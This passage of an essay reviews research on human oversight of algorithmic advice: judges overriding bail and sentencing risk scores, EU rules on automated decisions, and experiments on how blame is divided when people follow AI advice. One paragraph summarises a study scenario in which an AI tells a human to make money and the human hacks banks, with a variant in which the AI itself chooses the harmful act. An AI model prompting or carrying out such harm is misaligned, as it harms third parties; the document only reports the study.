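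The share of defendants who would return to court if released is unknown, but it should be the same in both groups because the case number decided who was in which, so it cancels out when we subtract one group's error rate from the other's. In Imai and colleagues' counts, 51.6% of the cases without the score ended in a signature bond and a return to court, and 23.1% in a signature bond and a missed date. With the score, the figures were 51.1% and 23.3%. The error rate was about 0.8 points higher with the score, a difference small enough to be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that showing the score did not significantly improve accuracy.

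They also found that in this court, the judge, by departing from the score, was more accurate about missed court dates and new violent crime than the score alone would have been. The score was too harsh, recommending cash bail for many people who would have caused no trouble.

A study of another court suggests the opposite. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. For each judge, the study estimated how much misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, overriding raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage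 points, or 15%.

The two results may differ because the researchers made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the number of releases fixed, so a judge could do better than the algorithm only by picking the right people to release, not by being more lenient. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the score's recommendations, over a third of which were for cash bail. Most defendants come back to court, so a judge who simply released more of them would make fewer errors, even without insight into who was dangerous. The Wisconsin judge may have had that insight too, but the comparison doesn't show it.

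The remaining 10% of the mid-Atlantic judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, much as Dr. Adams and Dr. Brown can have the same override rate. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant was released before trial and arrested for a serious violent crime.

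Time can't explain this difference, because all the judges worked under the same conditions. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. Longer hearings might have helped the other judges, but only if they had learned which of the extra facts to use.

The report a judge receives leaves out some useful facts. The Intercept (2020) reported that Kentucky's assessment treated people without a permanent address as likely to miss court. A manager at the Bail Project, a charity, said her homeless clients do return to court when the organisation helps them. A judge who knows about that help has a good reason to overrule the score.

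### Why judges depart

Judges are much readier to reject some recommendations than others. These shares come from the published counts and figures.

| Court | Lenient recommendations rejected | Harsh recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, bail | 11% | 48% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | 12% | More than half |
| Virginia, sentencing | More than half | Not comparable |
| Kentucky, bail | More than half (estimate) | None made |

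*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines Virginia's use of a risk score to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Fewer than half of the offenders the score recommended for this avoided incarceration. The score did have some influence, since people who scored just low enough for the recommendation got sentences about 23% shorter than people who just missed it. But total incarceration didn't change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

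One reason is that judges had an aim that the score did not include. Young people reoffend more and so get high scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for mercy, and they continued to do so. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the recommendations would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. Whether these departures improved outcomes therefore depends on how much weight a court should give to a defendant's age, which data on reoffending cannot settle.

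Kentucky's legislature tried to make bail more lenient. Judges already knew whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, and in June 2011 a new law added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. According to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, these defendants made up 90% of cases in the preceding months, and judges had released only 32% of them without money bail.

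*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by about half, or 10 to 15 percentage points. Judges still set money bail in more than half of the cases where the state advised against it. The effect on release was smaller. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, but Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the actual increase at 4.

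Results from the four courts suggest that judges mostly stay close to their usual severity. In Wisconsin the recommendations were harsher than the judge's usual decisions, and most departures were lenient. In Kentucky the recommendations were more lenient than local practice, and the departures were harsh. A high override rate can therefore look like independent review when judges are largely doing what they did before the algorithm was introduced.

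Judges who depart from the recommendation can also treat defendants unequally. Albright found that Black defendants in Kentucky gained less from the lenient recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges with more Black defendants responded to it less. The mid-Atlantic judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were also fairer, so discretion doesn't always have this effect.

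### The price of refusing

The Kentucky law also helps to show the risk of rejecting a recommendation. The judges' information about risk didn't change in June 2011, so a recommendation that merely informed them should have made no difference. Albright's explanation is that it protected them from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the public sees the mistake, but nobody sees the mistake of jailing someone who would have returned to court. After the law, part of the blame for a bad release could go to the legislature, but a judge who departs from a recommendation has no such protection.

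This protection from blame can help or harm. In Kentucky it encouraged releases that the legislature wanted. But if a flawed algorithm recommended detention, the same incentive would discourage a judge from releasing a defendant she rightly thought harmless. Judges in Wisconsin and the mid-Atlantic city rejected about half of the recommendations to detain, so fear of blame evidently isn't the only influence on their decisions.

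Judges, however, are unusually free to reject a machine's advice. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that rates the risk that inmates in Catalonia will reoffend. An official who accepts its rating can confirm it alone, but a different person must validate any change. Officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, even though only 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The extra validation is a sensible precaution against arbitrary changes, but it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. It may not be the main reason officials disagree so rarely, since they may not know how often the high ratings are wrong, and many of the other ratings are presumably right.

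Some reformers want to discourage judges from rejecting a machine's advice. Stevenson and Doleac argue in their Virginia study that risk scores are unlikely to achieve a policy's aims unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from the recommendations. A penalty makes sense if the recommendations are better than the judges' own decisions. But it would also deter the minority of judges who overrule the machine for good reasons, and those are the cases in which human review is valuable. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule on oversight will suit all judges, and raise the possibility of constraining only the least skilled.

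### Looking past the signature

In European law, whether a decision counts as automated now depends partly on how much the human relied on the machine. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21, which concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score for her. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if the lender makes the final decision. An employee's signature on the refusal therefore does not necessarily take the case outside the rules on automated decisions. The test doesn't depend on a fixed approval rate, which is sensible because a reviewer who checks accurate scores may agree with nearly all of them.

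The AI Act's oversight duty for high-risk systems concerns their design instead. The people who oversee a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and they should stay aware of automation bias. The Act does not set a minimum share of errors that they must catch. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as courts and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems used only for military purposes remain outside the Act.

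## Who is held responsible when a human follows machine advice

If Dr. Jones follows HealthComp's recommendation and Jason dies, people can at least hold him to account, which is part of the reason for having a human decide. But he can say that the machine advised the operation. How much people blame him depends on whether they accept that excuse and how much they think he could have done to prevent the death.

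### Paying to punish a selfish choice

Most studies of blame ask for ratings, which cost participants nothing. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, gave people money and let them spend it on punishment. (Leib and Köbis also worked on the earlier experiment in which AI advice led people to break ethical rules for profit.)

Sixty people first made a real choice: either keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offsetting charity. Before choosing, some read advice to be selfish, some read advice to share, and some read no advice. Other participants had written some of the advice, and GPT-4 had written the rest.

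A representative sample of 633 Americans then decided how much to punish these decision-makers. Each judged all ten combinations of choice and advice. For each combination, they had 70 points and could give up as many as 20, with each point taking three from the decision-maker. They knew what the advice recommended and whether a human or an AI had written it, but they didn't read it, and they couldn't punish the adviser. Leib and colleagues carried out one decision by each person in a randomly chosen tenth of the sample, so punishing could cost both sides real money.

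On average, they spent 5.27 points on punishing a selfish choice and 1.96 on punishing a generous one. After each punishment they also divided the responsibility on a slider, from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). These are the results for selfish choices:

| What the decision-maker had read | Points spent on punishment | Adviser's share of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 | – |
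| Human advice to be selfish | 4.35 | 37.8 |
| AI advice to be selfish | 4.33 | 35.7 |
| Human advice to share | 6.21 | 15.9 |
| AI advice to share | 6.03 | 16.6 |

Advice to be selfish partly excused selfish decision-makers, reducing their punishment by about a fifth. Those who had ignored advice to share were punished about an eighth more than those who had received no advice. The excuse made little difference to earnings. A selfish decision-maker lost about 13 points with it and 16 without it, and either way kept far more than the 60 points he would have had from sharing.

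Whether a human or an AI had given the advice made no detectable difference to the punishment. After advice to be selfish, the gap was 0.02 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3. The AI's advice could be a slightly better or worse excuse than the human's, but probably not by more than a third. Myers and Everett's participants had said they would blame someone more for following an AI's moral advice, but this experiment found no sign of that when punishment cost money.

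People who shared after a human advised them to be selfish received slightly more punishment than people who shared without advice (2.24 points versus 1.92). Some participants seem to have penalised people for ignoring advice even when the adviser was wrong, which is awkward for anyone whose job is to overrule bad advice.

### Punishment and responsibility

The slider gave a slightly different result. When decision-makers followed selfish advice, participants assigned about two points more of the responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI adviser, which left slightly more with the decision-maker who had followed the AI. Leib and colleagues see a gap between what people say and what they do. They suggest that participants may not have wanted to pay for extra punishment, or that the slider made them think about the adviser while the punishment question did not. They describe the responsibility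 ratings as exploratory.

There may be no gap to explain, though. With a human adviser, following selfish advice instead of ignoring advice to share moved about 22 points of responsibility to the adviser and cut the punishment by 1.86 points. At that rate, a two-point difference in responsibility would change the punishment by about 0.17 points, which the experiment was too small to detect.

The decision-makers in this game knew exactly what each option did, so the advice gave them an excuse but no information. Dr. Jones has a better defence if HealthComp underestimated the risk of the operation and he had no way of knowing. But unlike anyone in the game, he has a professional duty to check the advice.

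### Blame for the adviser

Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, asked about the adviser instead. In their story, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. A repairman can switch it to a side rail, where it will kill one miner. He asks his assistant, who is either a human or an advanced robot, for an opinion, and the assistant advises him either to switch the train or to leave it. Participants then rated how much blame the assistant deserved for the suggestion, from 0 to 10.

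| Advice | Human assistant | Robot assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the train, so that one dies | 3.30 | 4.16 |
| Leave the train, so that four die | 3.39 | 5.26 |

Participants blamed the robot more overall. The evidence for this is strong when the robot advised leaving the train on its track, but inconclusive when it advised switching it. Participants rated the robot that advised switching as more capable than a human who gave the same advice, but they considered human assistants more morally trustworthy.

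Starr and colleagues excluded from these averages the 39% of the 370 people reading about the robot who wrote that a robot was not a proper target of blame. If all of those people had rated the robot's blame at zero, its average over both kinds of advice would fall from about 4.7 to below 3, less than the human's 3.3. So people who were willing to blame the robot gave it more blame on average than the human received, but a large minority refused to blame it at all.

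Participants gave their ratings before they knew whether the repairman took the advice, and they didn't rate the repairman. So the experiment can't show whether a blameworthy adviser makes the person who follows its advice less blameworthy.

Lima and colleagues' work on bail has a similar gap because, in the experiment where the machine only advised, participants rated only the adviser, not the judge who made the decision. Each participant read eight cases drawn from real Florida defendants. An AI program or another human judge advised the judge to grant or deny bail, and the judge always followed the advice. Participants blamed the AI adviser about as much as the human one, and the other group did the same when the AI itself made the decision. For both kinds of adviser, participants agreed most with the statement that the adviser should justify its advice.

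People evidently do blame machines that only advise. But they can blame HealthComp without blaming Dr. Jones any less, because the total amount of blame isn't fixed. The slider that Leib and colleagues used fixes the total, so any blame given to HealthComp reduces his share.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a human who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the human protects the system's reputation.

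One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and drained the cooling water, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose repair set off the accident.

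In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her, and the manufacturer's built-in emergency braking was off while that software drove. The safety driver had been looking down. The local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

Elish argues that public accounts focused on these people's mistakes and neglected the designers and managers who had made such mistakes likely, though she doesn't claim that the people did nothing wrong. As a counterexample, she cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. It gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see that anything was wrong, and by the time the story became public, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

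Elish chose these accidents to illustrate her idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. They also concern the judgments in press coverage and official reports, which may differ from what people think when they know all the facts.

### The signature or the control

A moral crumple zone forms only if people blame the nearest human more than the machine and keep blaming that person even when he or she had little control. The experiments support the first condition better than the second.

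Shank, DeSanti and Maninger (2019), in *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?*, took four real cases in which an AI had caused a moral violation. They varied whether an AI decided alone, a human decided alone, an AI made a recommendation to a human, or a human monitored an AI. In both shared arrangements, participants faulted the AI less than the human. But they faulted a human who monitored an AI, and so left the decision to the machine, less than one who received a recommendation or decided alone.

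An earlier experiment found less sign of a crumple zone. *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) reports that after a violation people saw more wrongness in the AI, but not in its users, its programmer or the organisation behind it. Research on cars is also divided. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a paper on mock jurors, reports that one study found less blame for the automated driver when a human and a machine both made mistakes, while another found more.

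The most direct evidence that people shift responsibility towards the human comes from *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, 602 people read about a bank employee who had processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. The team had made a serious or a minor error, and the text didn't say who had caused it. Participants gave the employee about 65% of the responsibility when the partner was an AI, and 51% to 54% when it was a colleague. In another experiment, people who imagined being the employee also took more responsibility when their partner was an AI (48%) than when it was a colleague (41%).

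Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is autonomy, because people assume that an AI works within limits set by others and that the human could question or overrule it. Ratings of autonomy accounted for slightly less than half of the shift, but participants rated autonomy and responsibility in the same sitting, and the researchers did not preregister the studies. If this explanation is right, people assign responsibility according to how much control they assume the human had. An employee who could only approve the AI's output would get the same 65% from people who didn't know about this restriction.

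This fits the other results fairly well. People assigned less fault to the human monitors in Shank and colleagues' study because the text told them that the human was only monitoring. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a human to make money, and the human decided on their own to hack banks. Participants blamed the human more, and when the roles were swapped, they blamed the AI more. Here too, participants put more blame on whoever they could see choosing the harmful act.

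Lima and colleagues explain their results with the Path Model of Blame, a psychological model that also clarifies the problem for a token reviewer. When harm is unintended, people ask whether someone should have prevented it and whether he could have. Anyone can see from Dr. Jones's signature that he should have caught HealthComp's mistake. Whether he could have caught it depends on how much time and information he had, which outsiders rarely see. If they know only about the signature, they will probably blame him about as much as any doctor who made a bad decision, or perhaps slightly less because a machine advised it.

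This is an inference, because none of these experiments describes a reviewer whose approval is a formality. People who knew the facts may well blame the hospital if it gave him half a minute per case and punished delays. But if he had an hour and signed without reading, they could reasonably blame him more than a doctor who thought hard and got it wrong.

People with less control over a decision don't necessarily see others as more responsible for it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations, while an AI left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Their ratings of the AI's and its developer's responsibility did not change with the number of actions left. A hospital that narrows Dr. Jones's options to a single button can't assume that he will see the system or its makers as more responsible.

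Courts have to assign responsibility to someone who can pay. Leib and colleagues describe American lawyers who were fined between $1,000 and $15,000 after relying on AI-generated advice. That seems fair, since a lawyer can check whether a case exists before citing it. Leib and colleagues also describe an airline that denied responsibility for its chatbot's wrong advice to a customer, but was held liable by a court. No employee had approved the advice, so the airline couldn't blame someone closer to the mistake, as it could have if a token reviewer had signed off.

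The effect on juries is an open question. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can and can't blame the AI. A machine has no money, so any share of fault that jurors would have given it must go to someone else, or the victim goes uncompensated for that share. Jurors could find it convenient to blame Dr. Jones for it, and his best defence might be a record of how many cases he had to approve that day. Disciplining him would not fix the cause, because the next reviewer would get the same recommendations and the same half minute for each.
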